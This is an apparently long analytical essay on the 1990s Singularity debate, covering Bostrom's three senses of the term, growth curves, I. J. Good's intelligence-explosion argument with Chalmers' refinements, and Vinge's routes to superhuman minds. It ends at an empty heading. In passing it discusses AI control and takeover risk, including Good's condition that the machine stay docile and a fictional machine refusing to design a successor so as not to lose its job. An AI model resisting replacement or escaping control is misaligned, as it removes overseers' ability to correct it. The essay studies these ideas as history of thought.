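# The early Singularity hypothesis and whether it requires superintelligence

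## The Singularity debate of the 1990s and its terms

The technological Singularity is a predicted break in human history, when technology changes life so fast or so deeply that human affairs cannot go on as before. The idea has older roots, but it took its present shape in the 1990s among a small circle of programmers, scientists, philosophers and science-fiction authors. Most of them expected that superintelligence, meaning machines or enhanced humans that far exceed the best human minds, would one day exist. They disagreed about how it related to the Singularity. Some thought superintelligence was the Singularity, and others thought it was the most likely cause. A few expected the break to have another cause, or expected superintelligence to arrive without a break following.

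### The transhumanists and their technologies

Most of these writers belonged to a movement known as transhumanism. In *What is Transhumanism?*, Bostrom (1998), then a philosopher at the London School of Economics, wrote that futurologists and politicians assumed that wealth, tools and culture can change while human nature stays the same. He described the rejection of this assumption as the starting point of transhumanism, which held that human nature could change too. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a much later New Yorker profile of Nick Bostrom, calls the movement "fractious" and quasi-utopian, and the surviving emails support the description "fractious".

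The Extropians were its mostly libertarian wing. They took their name from *Extropy*, a magazine that Max More and Tom Morrow created in 1988. "Extropy" was meant as the opposite of entropy and as a measure of intelligence, vitality and room for growth. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* (Krieger, Forste and colleagues) lists the Extropians' enthusiasms: life extension, space development, artificial intelligence, "smart drugs", and cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them. They argued daily on the Extropians email list. Longer papers went to the *Journal of Transhumanism*, where the economist Robin Hanson published "Is a Singularity Just Around the Corner?"

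An upload, one of two hypothetical technologies that recur throughout the debate, is a copy of a human mind that runs on a computer. The FAQ starts from the premise that memory, belief and self-awareness lie in the connections between neurons. A fine enough scan would record those connections, and a program that modelled each neuron, and rewired itself as a brain does when it learns, ought to behave as the same person. This would require a good copy of the brain but no theory of intelligence. Krieger and colleagues expected uploads to run hundreds to thousands of times faster than a biological brain. At a thousand times the speed, a year of thinking would take just under nine hours.

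Molecular nanotechnology is a manufacturing method, proposed by the engineer Eric Drexler, in which programmable machines build objects atom by atom. The physicist Richard Feynman had pointed out in 1959 that no known law forbids it, and its advocates often cited bacteria, which are molecular machinery and can copy themselves in as little as fifteen minutes. The most important product for the Singularity debate was a desktop factory that could make another within hours. If each copy took ten hours, one factory would become about a thousand in 100 hours. The FAQ gives ten years as the earliest date for this technology, and 20 or 25 as its author's guess.

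### The word

The mathematician John von Neumann is the first person known to have used "singularity" in this way. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled the remark in a 1958 memorial tribute, which Sandberg (2009) quotes in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. The two men had been discussing how technology kept advancing faster and faster. This seemed to be leading humanity towards "some essential singularity", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

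Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, popularized the word "Singularity". He had spoken about the idea since the 1980s and set it out in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which forecast that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. Vinge quoted Ulam's recollection of von Neumann's remark in the paper, but observed that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress, not superhuman minds. The idea of superhuman minds came from another mathematician, I. J. Good, who had argued in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine would design still better ones. Von Neumann's remark is the oldest known use of the word, and it describes a break in history without superintelligence, which counts against making superintelligence part of the word's meaning.

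The mathematical sound of the word "Singularity" has caused confusion. Vinge explained in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) that he meant a place where some regular property is lost, not necessarily one where anything becomes infinite. He had given much the same explanation in 1998, when Peter McCluskey, a member of the circle, asked for a less misleading name and proposed "the transcendence". Vinge liked the suggestion but noted that it had religious associations of its own.

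### The exchange of 1998

McCluskey's complaint was part of the circle's fullest argument on the subject. Robin Hanson organised it because he thought conversations about the Singularity wandered too much to get anywhere. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's writings, and thirteen did so (Hanson, 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). He limited each comment to 1,500 words (Hanson, 1998, *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*). Vinge answered all thirteen in writing, and two weeks of open discussion on the Extropians list followed, starting on 6 September.

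Among the thirteen, Bostrom distinguished the different claims that people made using the word "Singularity". Hanson disputed the idea that smarter minds must mean faster growth. Max More, the philosopher who had co-founded *Extropy*, expected superintelligence to speed up history without causing a sharp break in it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist of artificial intelligence who turned nineteen during the discussion, argued that the Singularity was both desirable and close to inevitable. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher, asked whether new technology spreads quickly enough to stop one small group from leaving everyone else behind. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that we already know some of the limits on any future mind from physics and the theory of computation.

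Three novelists also contributed to the debate. Gregory Benford, who was also a physicist, predicted that most of humanity would take no part in the Singularity. David Brin placed the idea in a long line of dreams about human transcendence, and Damien Broderick had already written a popular book on it, *The Spike* (1997). The remaining four contributors were McCluskey, Alexander Chislenko, Mitchell Porter and Damien Sullivan. Chislenko had stopped believing in any single decisive event. Porter wanted to sort scenarios by the assumptions on which they differ, and Sullivan suggested on the list that companies and markets already do what no single mind could.

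The commenters were mostly sympathisers rather than a cross-section of expert opinion. Hanson had also invited Good, Drexler, the artificial-intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky, the roboticist Hans Moravec, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the economist Hal Varian, but none of them sent a comment. The objections reflected the group's sympathies. Vinge remarked that his usual audiences doubted whether anyone could build a mind equal to a human one. The commenters mostly did not raise that doubt, and objected instead to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

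Vinge's reply reduced his position to two propositions. The first was that the creation of superhuman intelligence looked plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and the second was that the progress that followed would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. Neither was about speed, which frustrated Hanson, who had hoped to pin down a claim about how fast things would change. By 16 September he had given up, concluding that Vinge's concept came to little more than "big changes" once there are superhumans. In *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) complained that Hanson was treating the Singularity as an idea in Vinge's mind and judging it by its coherence. Yudkowsky thought it enough if someone else could support Vinge's vision with a coherent analysis.

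The exchange later reached a wider readership in an anthology, *The Transhumanist Reader*. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013), the chapter there, includes eight of the thirteen commentators and omits Benford, McCluskey, Porter, Sullivan and Yudkowsky.

### Bostrom's three claims

Bostrom's contribution has lasted best as a piece of vocabulary. He pointed out that different authors, and sometimes one author on different occasions, had used "the singularity" for at least three things:

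- Verticality: a point in time at which technological development becomes extremely fast.
- Superintelligence: the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence.
- Unpredictability: a point in time beyond which we can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

Bostrom thought Vinge seemed to believe all three, but it was not clear which belonged to the definition of the Singularity. If superhuman machines arrive and technology advances rapidly, but people have predicted the result fairly well, one could say either that there has been no Singularity or that there has been one and Vinge was partly mistaken about it. Bostrom thought this a purely verbal question, but worth settling so that people did not talk past each other.

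Bostrom preferred to keep Unpredictability out of the definition. In *Re: Black Goo* (1997), replying to a list member who had defined the Singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless, he noted that such a point depends on who is looking. If he could say something meaningful about the far future, the Singularity would not occur for him, however violently the world changed. Krieger and colleagues make a related point about Vinge's version, that a horizon moves as one walks towards it. I find no good answer to this in the exchange.

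The objection is a serious one for anybody who wants the Singularity to be an event with a date.

Bostrom's three claims have held up as a classification. Eleven years later, Sandberg found nine meanings of the term in the literature, which fell mainly into three similar groups: accelerating change, a prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

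Verticality is a claim about the shape of a growth curve, which could be exponential or hyperbolic. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the formula reaches infinity at a definite date. If two quantities start at 1 and both take ten years to double for the first time, the exponential one keeps doubling every ten years, while the hyperbolic one takes five years for its next doubling, then two and a half, and so on.

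| Size | Year reached, exponential | Year reached, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 15 |
| 8 | 30 | 17.5 |
| 16 | 40 | 18.75 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 19.98 |

The second quantity follows the formula 20/(20 − t), where t is the year, which is undefined at year 20. The exponential curve has no such date; it keeps getting steeper forever and looks equally dramatic wherever one stops drawing it.

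Sandberg covers both cases with one equation, X′ = gX^φ, in which X is the stock of knowledge, X′ is the speed at which it grows, and g is a constant. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential. If φ is greater than 1, the speed of growth rises more than proportionally with the stock of knowledge, and X becomes infinite in finite time. In the hyperbolic column above, φ is 2.

A simple feedback loop produces such a curve. Better technology feeds more people, more people have more ideas, and the ideas improve technology. In the economist Michael Kremer's model of this loop, which Sandberg reviews, income per head stays at subsistence level and the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. Population then grows in proportion to its square, the φ = 2 case again.

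Hardly anyone believes that a real quantity will become infinite. Sandberg favours reading the formula's breakdown as a sign that some other process must take over near that date. The historical evidence for a hyperbola is also not very firm. Krieger and colleagues mention that a hyperbola fits lists of important historical events better than an exponential does, but add that this could be observational selection bias, since recent events are easier to notice.

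The choice of curve affects whether a Singularity requires superintelligence. A hyperbolic trend implies a crisis without any assumption about thinking machines. The trends that the transhumanists usually cited were exponential. *Predictions from Philosophy?* (Bostrom 1997), for example, gives scientific knowledge a doubling time of 10 to 20 years. Predicting a break from an exponential trend requires adding a threshold, and the usual choice was the human brain. The FAQ estimates that a brain had about 50,000 times the raw power of the computers one could buy in 1998 for the cost of hiring an engineer. With a doubling every two years, sixteen doublings would close the gap in 32 years. The curve stays the same when it crosses that threshold, so the break has to come from what the machines can then do.

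### Sandberg's three versions

By 1998 Sandberg had drawn his own distinction between three versions of the Singularity, which Broderick reported in his comment. In the first, the transcension, people change themselves by augmentation or uploading into something entirely different and unknowable. The second is the inflexion point, at which progress stops accelerating and begins to slow. The third is the prediction horizon, or wall, after which the world is too strange for us to foresee. This version is close to Bostrom's Unpredictability.

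The inflexion point, the time when progress is fastest, has no counterpart in Bostrom's list. Krieger and colleagues give it as their first definition of the Singularity. They argue that progress must slow as it nears physical limits such as the speed of light, so this time will come only once in human history. The definition assumes that progress follows an S-shaped curve, growing slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off under some ceiling. In the standard equation for such a curve, growth is fastest at exactly half the ceiling. A Singularity in this sense could occur without any superhuman mind.

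Sandberg considered the transcension the most dangerous version because people who accept it tend to stop thinking. They end the discussion by saying that nothing about the world afterwards can be predicted, much as a believer might appeal to the will of God.

### Three ways to "require" superintelligence

With these terms in hand, the claim that a Singularity requires superintelligence can mean three different things.

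The claim that the Singularity requires superintelligence can be true by definition. The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky helped to found, later defined the Singularity as the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, and on that definition no evidence could show that a Singularity can happen without superintelligence. Critics can only object that the definition is a poor choice, for instance because it excludes von Neumann's use of the word. The definition also doesn't settle whether the Singularity requires machine superintelligence, since a superhuman mind need not be a machine. Finney (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, pointed out that in Vinge's own novel *Marooned in Realtime* the Singularity seems to come from technology that joins people into a group mind.

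Superintelligence can also be treated as a necessary cause of the Singularity. One can define the Singularity by its effects, as Verticality or Unpredictability, and then claim that only superhuman intelligence could produce them. This is an empirical claim, and a single other route to those effects would refute it. Bostrom considered nanotechnology as such a route and rejected it. He thought progress would be very fast by present standards, but that the work of designing complicated machines would still hold it back. Vinge agreed, and expected that without superintelligence the tools and design problems would become so complex that progress would level off.

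On the strongest reading, superintelligence is sufficient as well as necessary for the break with the past. Someone can accept that it is necessary and still deny that it is sufficient. More denied this by describing a world that contains superintelligences and goes on much as before, only faster. The claim therefore needs an argument about speed. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, thought the real disagreement was about speed, since most people will grant that enormous changes are possible over a billion years, while Vinge expected them within a few years of the first superhuman machines. Vinge argued by analogy with past progress. People are building devices that run simulations faster than brains can, and he found it plausible that the speedup would look like Verticality to humans. But he called Verticality only "a plausible side effect" of superintelligence, and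 he hoped for a slow transition because it would be safer. A change that took a century would still be a Singularity in Vinge's sense, though perhaps not in the sense of Verticality.

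## Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Anyone who thinks superintelligence would be enough to cause a break in history has to explain why rapid change would follow the first superhuman machine. The usual explanation is British statistician I. J. Good's argument about machines that design better machines. He is best known for his 1965 paper, but he had worked on the idea for years, and the earlier versions give more of his reasons.

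### The IBM lecture and the essay of 1962

Good (1959), *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, already wrote of an "explosion" in a lecture given at IBM's research laboratory in December 1958. Most of the lecture concerns the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's learning machine made of artificial neurons. Near the end, Good considered what would happen if such work succeeded. He wrote that once people had a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could set it to designing an even better one, and an explosion would then "clearly occur". People would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. Good thought the result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

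Good had another reason to expect sudden change that did not depend on machines designing machines. He suspected that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it came close to a "critical size". If so, the transition from having no very good machines to having a great many excellent ones would be very short. He therefore favoured research on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

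In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby for many times the expense, and "the baby Newton and better" for a small percentage more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected an explosive development in science to follow, with giant strides every month in fields such as medicine. In a note, he defined "explosive" as far faster than has ever occurred before in any science. The same note cites a book review he published in 1951, so the idea was at least seven years older than the IBM lecture.

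### The argument of 1965

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, fitted the whole argument into three sentences. Step by step, it goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
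4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good's argument relies heavily on his definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. If design is an intellectual activity, such a machine also surpasses every human at design, so Good did not need to show separately that a very clever machine would be a good engineer. A machine that beat every human at mathematics and chess but designed computers no better than a competent engineer does would not be ultraintelligent in Good's sense, and his argument would not apply to it.

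The hard question is whether anyone can build a machine that meets the definition. Good's case that someone could was mostly a guess about cost. B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be poor value, but he thought it "fairly probable" that engineers who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. His steps from lizard to baby to Newton rest on the same assumption, that a somewhat bigger brain of the same general kind would be much better.

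Good considered how this assumption could fail. In a note to the 1962 essay, he wondered whether a brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organise, just as businesses and countries can grow too large. That would explain why people are not much more intelligent than they are. He preferred more ordinary explanations, such as that a larger head would make us top-heavy. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling well below the intelligence of gifted humans, but he doubted it.

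### The machine Good had in mind

Good opened his 1965 paper with the claim that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He gave very little argument for it. He wrote that the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and that machines might solve the social problems they caused as well as those "created by microbes and men". In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the filmmaker Barrat recounts that Good broke German codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, working with Alan Turing and some of the earliest computers. Barrat suggests that, having seen machines help to defeat one mortal threat, Good could easily have hoped that better machines would deal with the nuclear arms race. This is Barrat's inference, and Good's paper does not mention the arms race. Good's longtime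 assistant also told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

The paper is mostly about how to build the machine. Good estimated that the human cerebral cortex has about five billion neurons, each with thousands of connections, and that a great many of them work at once. Electronic parts might become a million times faster than neurons, but he did not think speed alone would make up for the brain's parallelism. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with a vast number of units working simultaneously, and that it would most likely be a very large artificial neural network. Short-range radio transmitters might connect the units, and the accuracy of the tuning would set the strength of each connection. The network would use an ordinary computer for more formal reasoning. Its teachers would train it much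 like a child, with positive and negative reinforcement. It would need to be good at ordinary language so that they could teach it quickly and it could later teach them. Barrat thinks Good was more right about neural networks than he realized.

Good estimated that simulating a whole human being would cost about $100 billion, at ten dollars for each artificial neuron. To judge whether this was worth paying, he borrowed another author's estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and valued an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much. But he was uncertain whether the value would be positive or negative, because the machine might make the human race redundant. He doubted that anyone would offer more than a thousandth of a Keynes, or £100 million, before the machine existed.

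In the IBM lecture, Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain, if it came within a century at all, would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range from about 1972 to 1988. In 1962 he guessed 1978. By 1965 he said only that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century.

People who quote the paper often leave out the condition about control, as Barrat points out, though Vinge kept it in *Technological Singularity*. The condition is odd because people are to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, so it has to be docile before anyone knows how to keep it docile. Good offered no method for achieving this in 1965. In 1962 he had suggested that there should eventually be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations. He supposed that if America and Russia each built one first, the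 two machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to join together.

### From a better machine to an explosion

The phrase "even better machines" can mean machines better than humans could design or machines better than their own designer. A machine that surpasses humans at design can produce the first kind, but it does not immediately follow that it can produce the second. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplied the missing step. If humans designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it cannot be better than the best machine humans can design. Since it is a better designer than humans are, it can improve on that best machine and therefore design one better than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor. If each machine uses this ability, the result is a series of increasingly intelligent machines.

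But intelligence can increase with every generation of machines without ever increasing very much. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of intelligence. In one case, each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before. In the other, which Chalmers himself raises, the first gain is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on.

| Generation | Each gain is 10% | Each gain is half the last |
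|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 118.4 |
| 5 | 161.1 | 120.6 |
| 10 | 259.4 | 121.3 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 121.4 |

Every machine in the right-hand column designs a better one, as Good said it would, yet none is as much as 25% more intelligent than the first. Good's premises are consistent with both columns, and he did not state the further premise he needed to rule out the right-hand one.

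Chalmers gave the name "proportionality thesis" to the claim that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He used it in an argument by mathematical induction. Let AI₁ be the first machine more intelligent than any human, let AI₀ be its creator, and let δ be the ratio of AI₁'s intelligence to AI₀'s. By the proportionality thesis, the best system AI₁ can create is at least δ times as intelligent as the best system AI₀ can create. So AI₁ can create an AI₂ at least δ times as intelligent as itself, AI₂ can create an AI₃ at least δ times as intelligent as itself, and so on. If δ is 1.1, the series passes a hundred times its starting level at the 49th step. Chalmers needed the thesis to hold only until the series reached superintelligence, by which he meant a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that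 person is beyond a mouse.

The thesis could be false if intelligence has an upper limit not far above ours, if greater intelligence does not make for better designers, or if the returns diminish as in the right-hand column. Chalmers found the thesis plausible but thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious of these difficulties. Good's definitions cannot settle the question, and Yudkowsky still treated it as an open problem in a later study that starts from Good's paragraph.

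The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. "Proportionate" has meaning only relative to a scale, and Chalmers conceded that an argument that works on one scale of intelligence will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore required a scale that agrees well enough with our ordinary judgments of who is more intelligent than whom. Those judgments come from comparing people and animals, and they are little help in deciding whether one superhuman machine is 10% more intelligent than another.

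Replacing intelligence with a narrower ability avoids part of this problem. Chalmers showed that the argument needs only some ability that amplifies itself, so that systems with more of it can create systems with proportionately more still. Programming might be such an ability, but the explosion would then be in programming skill, and it would spread to medicine or diplomacy only if skill in those fields rose too. Good's definition makes this condition easy to miss, because it requires the first machine to be superhuman at everything. He expected the problems of science and medicine to be solved quickly, which assumes that later machines would keep improving in every field together.

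Good also went from saying that a machine could design better machines to saying that an intelligence explosion would follow. He knew a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job, and replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. This reply covers a machine that does not want to be replaced, but not one that has no wish to improve, or one that people forbid to improve. Chalmers allowed for such cases by adding "absent defeaters" to his premises. Defeaters include disasters, shortages of resources, unwillingness and deliberate prevention. He thought that a lack of motivation, or a contrary motivation, was most likely to stop an explosion.

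Even if every gain were as large as the last, the argument does not specify how long each generation takes. If each new design took a century, the value in the left-hand column would take nearly five thousand years to rise a hundredfold. Chalmers therefore added that the machines would run on much faster hardware than brains. He distinguished this from what he called the speed explosion, an idea the researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985. If machines with human-level intelligence design faster processors, each doubling of their speed halves the time until the next, so their speed follows a hyperbolic curve. This requires the machines to become faster but not more intelligent, and either explosion could happen without the other.

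### What the argument does not claim

No step in Good's argument depends on his forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century. He gave that forecast in the paper's conclusions, which he described as primarily the opinions of the writer. The century ended without such a machine, so he was wrong about the timing, but someone who accepts the argument can still expect one later.

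Good also did not argue that the future after the explosion is unknowable, or suggest that the machines' intelligence limits prediction. He wrote that the explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way", and he declined to guess on what principles ultraintelligent machines would design their successors. But in 1962 he had already imagined many effects of such machines, including overpopulation because they had eliminated disease, and unemployment because they had designed efficient robots.

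Good never used the word "Singularity", as Barrat notes. Later writers applied it to his argument, and Chalmers treated Good's intelligence explosion as the core meaning of the term. Good argued for the claim Bostrom calls Superintelligence. His remarks about monthly strides and a short transition suggest that he also expected what Bostrom calls Verticality, but his three sentences from 1965 do not establish it.

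Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine would lead to an explosion, but he did not claim that only such a machine could. In 1962 he wrote that if machine intelligence turned out to have a ceiling, the main hope of explosive progress would lie in specially bred men and women of greater genius than anyone before them, who might then find a way to remove the ceiling for machines.

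## Vinge: superhuman intelligence is what makes it a Singularity

Vernor Vinge went further than Good and made superhuman intelligence the essential feature of the Singularity. He expected that without it, technology would become very powerful and then stop improving.

### The column of 1983

Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In a 2001 interview, excerpted in the dictionary entry *Singularity*, he recalled thinking on the panel that things would be very different soon after anyone created a human-equivalent intelligence. The "creative impetus" would no longer come from us, so the results would be in some sense unknowable. He turned this idea into a 900-word column for the January 1983 issue of *Omni*. He calls the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*.

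In the column, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that human history would then reach "a kind of singularity". He described this transition as being as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He thought the prospect already troubled science-fiction writers, who could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. To set an intelligible story more than a century ahead, a writer had to put a nuclear war in between.

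In this passage, Vinge puts the greater intelligence first and the break in history follows from it, with no mention of a growth curve. In the 2001 interview, he used this to distinguish his view from von Neumann's. Von Neumann had also thought that technological progress would lead to an unknowable situation, but for Vinge the fundamental reason was that "technology creates something that is smarter than human".

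### Four routes to a superhuman mind

Vinge gave the full version of his argument in March 1993, at a symposium that NASA sponsored. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he predicted a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth, probably between 2005 and 2030. He gave its "precise cause" as the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence, and listed four ways this might happen:

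- Artificial intelligence: someone develops computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Networks: a large computer network, perhaps together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
- Interfaces: people and computers work together so closely that we can reasonably consider the users superhumanly intelligent.
- Biology: scientists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

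Only the first route requires a separate machine mind. Humans are part of the superhuman mind in the interface route and probably in the network route, and the biological route improves the human mind itself. So Vinge claims that the Singularity requires superhuman intelligence, but not that it requires AI.

Vinge took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence, since the others would remain open if one failed. But all four would be set back if computers stopped improving. Vinge noted that the first three rely largely on better computer hardware, and when he annotated the essay in 2003, in *Technological Singularity*, he added that the fourth, biology, relies on it indirectly.

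Vinge called the combination of people with computers and networks "intelligence amplification", and thought it was very likely a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than pure AI. He reasoned that the human brain already works, so building on it ought to be easier than working out what humans are and then building machines that replicate all of it. He thought that even in 1993, a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the maximum score on any written intelligence test.

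Most of the projects Vinge suggested were modest. Chess organisers could admit teams of humans and computers to some tournaments, and programmers could design office networks that made a group more effective than its members. He thought the Internet was developing fastest and might "run us into the Singularity before anything else". Direct links to the brain were further off. Even a link carrying 100 bits per second would help stroke patients, but a link to the optic nerve, at about a million bits per second, would require surgeons to place an enormous web of electrodes very precisely. When Vinge reread Good's 1965 paper for the 2003 notes, he found that Good had also proposed human-computer chess teams and had suggested a human-machine partnership as a step towards the ultraintelligent machine.

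Vinge was writing fiction about enhanced minds long before 1993. The hero of his story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is a chimpanzee whose intelligence experimenters have raised to human level. *Singularity*, another list member's reply to Finney's message about the group mind in *Marooned in Realtime*, pointed out that superhuman minds that are purely AI do not appear in Vinge's fiction until *A Fire Upon the Deep*. For the biological route, Vinge could cite Greg Bear's story "Blood Music", in which, according to the SF Encyclopedia, biological technology very rapidly turns humans into posthumans.

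Vinge had hoped that amplification would also be safer than AI, but he was disappointed. He thought it might create "a rather sinister elite", and that people carry millions of years of evolved competitiveness, whereas a mind designed from scratch might be more benign. He was somewhat more hopeful in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, where he suggested that amplified researchers might at least keep up with events as the runaway approached.

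Vinge's list is so broad that it is hard to say where superhuman intelligence begins. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), a selection of messages from the Extropians mailing list, includes one in which Damien Sullivan argued that firms already qualify. He wrote that no one person fully understands a Boeing 747, yet companies build them, so as far as superhuman accomplishments go, the Singularity has already happened. In *Singularity*, a message that Hanson forwarded to the mailing list, Vinge recalled that someone in the audience at a 1982 AI conference thought it had happened centuries ago.

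If companies are superhuman minds, then they have existed for a long time without making history unintelligible, so the existence of superhuman minds is not enough for a Singularity. Vinge therefore needs a stricter definition of "superhuman" than "able to do what no single person can".

### The simulation argument

Vinge expected fast change because some processes can test ideas faster than others. Natural selection tests designs in the world itself, which in Vinge's words "acts as its own simulator". A variant of an animal lives or dies, and the results take generations to accumulate.

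Vinge thought humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could because we can test actions in our heads. Someone who wonders whether a log will bear their weight can imagine it breaking and look for a thicker one without falling into the river. We are now building devices that can run such simulations much faster than we can, and he concluded that this would take us into a regime as different from the human past as we are from the lower animals.

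Vinge then added Good's feedback loop. If greater intelligence speeds up progress, that progress can include creating still more intelligent entities, "on a still-shorter time scale". Good's argument left open how quickly one machine would follow another, and the simulation argument gives a reason to expect them to follow quickly. Vinge wrote that the old rules might be thrown away "in the blink of an eye".

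Hanson's best reading of this argument was that progress speeds up as the processors involved get faster, and he saw two problems with that claim. Progress had sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years, although human brains had not become faster. Computers had also become far faster over the previous century without speeding up progress much.

Hal Finney, another member of the list, defended Vinge, arguing in Finney et al. that Hanson's reading was too simple. Computer simulations can also be larger and more detailed than anything a person can imagine. The chess computer Deep Blue, for example, could examine billions of positions. There might also be a threshold below which computers contribute little. If the trends of the time continued, computers would provide most of the thinking power on Earth within a few decades. Finney thought that if they also had problem-solving methods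 as good as ours, our ability to solve problems might plausibly grow by a similar factor, first thousands of times and then millions.

Hanson replied that even this gave a doubling time of perhaps two years, and he was not sure that was fast enough for Vinge. Finney had also suggested that laboratories might produce ideas far faster than society could adopt them. Hanson answered that this was nothing new, since there have always been many more ideas than people could put into practice.

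Hanson's first objection shows that progress can speed up without faster brains, presumably because people learned to farm, write and trade. Faster minds could still make a difference. His second objection partly supports Vinge. Twentieth-century computers ran simulations quickly, but people still had to decide what to simulate and interpret the results. If the person is the slowest part of the process, a faster computer saves little time. A large speedup would need a machine that could also do the person's part, which is a reason to think intelligence matters more than computing power.

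The argument is weaker on how large the speedup would be. A simulation is limited by the knowledge that goes into it, and some questions can only be answered by testing in the real world. Vinge had no estimate of how much research time is spent thinking and how much is spent waiting for experiments. His analogy with natural selection can't provide one, because it compares two ways of testing an idea but doesn't show how often the faster way is enough.

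### Stent's golden age

Vinge stated his central claim just after quoting von Neumann's remark: "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity." Without superhumanity, he wrote, we would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He cited *The Coming of the Golden Age*, a 1969 book in which the molecular biologist Gunther Stent predicted the end of progress.

Later in the paper, Vinge described how such a future might come about. Single neurons might do far more computing than most people believe, in which case the computers of 1992 could be as much as ten billion times less powerful than a brain. Or the philosophers who thought machines could never have minds might be right. In either case, hardware would keep improving for a while, but each generation would be harder to design than the last. Because engineers would be unable to automate the design work, performance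 would begin to level off in the early 2000s. People would have some very powerful machines, but nothing would ever "wake up". The period would probably look like a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress.

The best argument for Vinge's definition is that very fast progress could not last without superhuman minds. More advanced technology is more complicated, and unaided human minds can manage only so much complication, so progress slows unless something more capable takes over the design work. This gives Vinge an answer to the objection that he has simply chosen to reserve the word "Singularity" for superhuman minds, when very fast progress of any kind would deserve it. If the argument is right, even people who define the Singularity as what Bostrom calls Verticality should expect it to require superintelligence.

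In his 1998 reply to Chislenko, Vinge described his stories set in the "Slow Zone", a region of space where superhuman intelligence never arises. Many good things happen there, but technology reaches its limits within a few hundred years, and people look back on our time as the "era of failed dreams". For the same reason, he agreed with Bostrom that nanotechnology alone would not produce a Singularity.

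Stent's book gives this argument limited support. According to Vinge, Stent said that the development of transhuman intelligence would be *sufficient* to make his forecast fail. Vinge's argument requires it to be *necessary*, so that nothing else could keep progress going, and he bases that on his own claim about complexity.

Sullivan described a development that fits neither of Vinge's futures. Engineers already used software to lay out chips and to simulate them before building them. Each chip helped them design a faster one, and Sullivan doubted that they could have built the chips of 1998 without earlier ones. He saw no reason why this process should be explosive rather than exponential. But it does not have to level off either. Progress might continue at a steady exponential rate for a long time, with ordinary people using better and better tools.

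Vinge could reply that people with sufficiently good tools are amplified minds, and so fall under his interface route. This would preserve the claim that progress requires superhuman intelligence, but make it nearly impossible to refute, since any designers who kept progress going would count as superhuman. The claim has definite content only if there is an independent way to tell a superhuman mind from a well-equipped human one.

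### Weak and strong superhumanity

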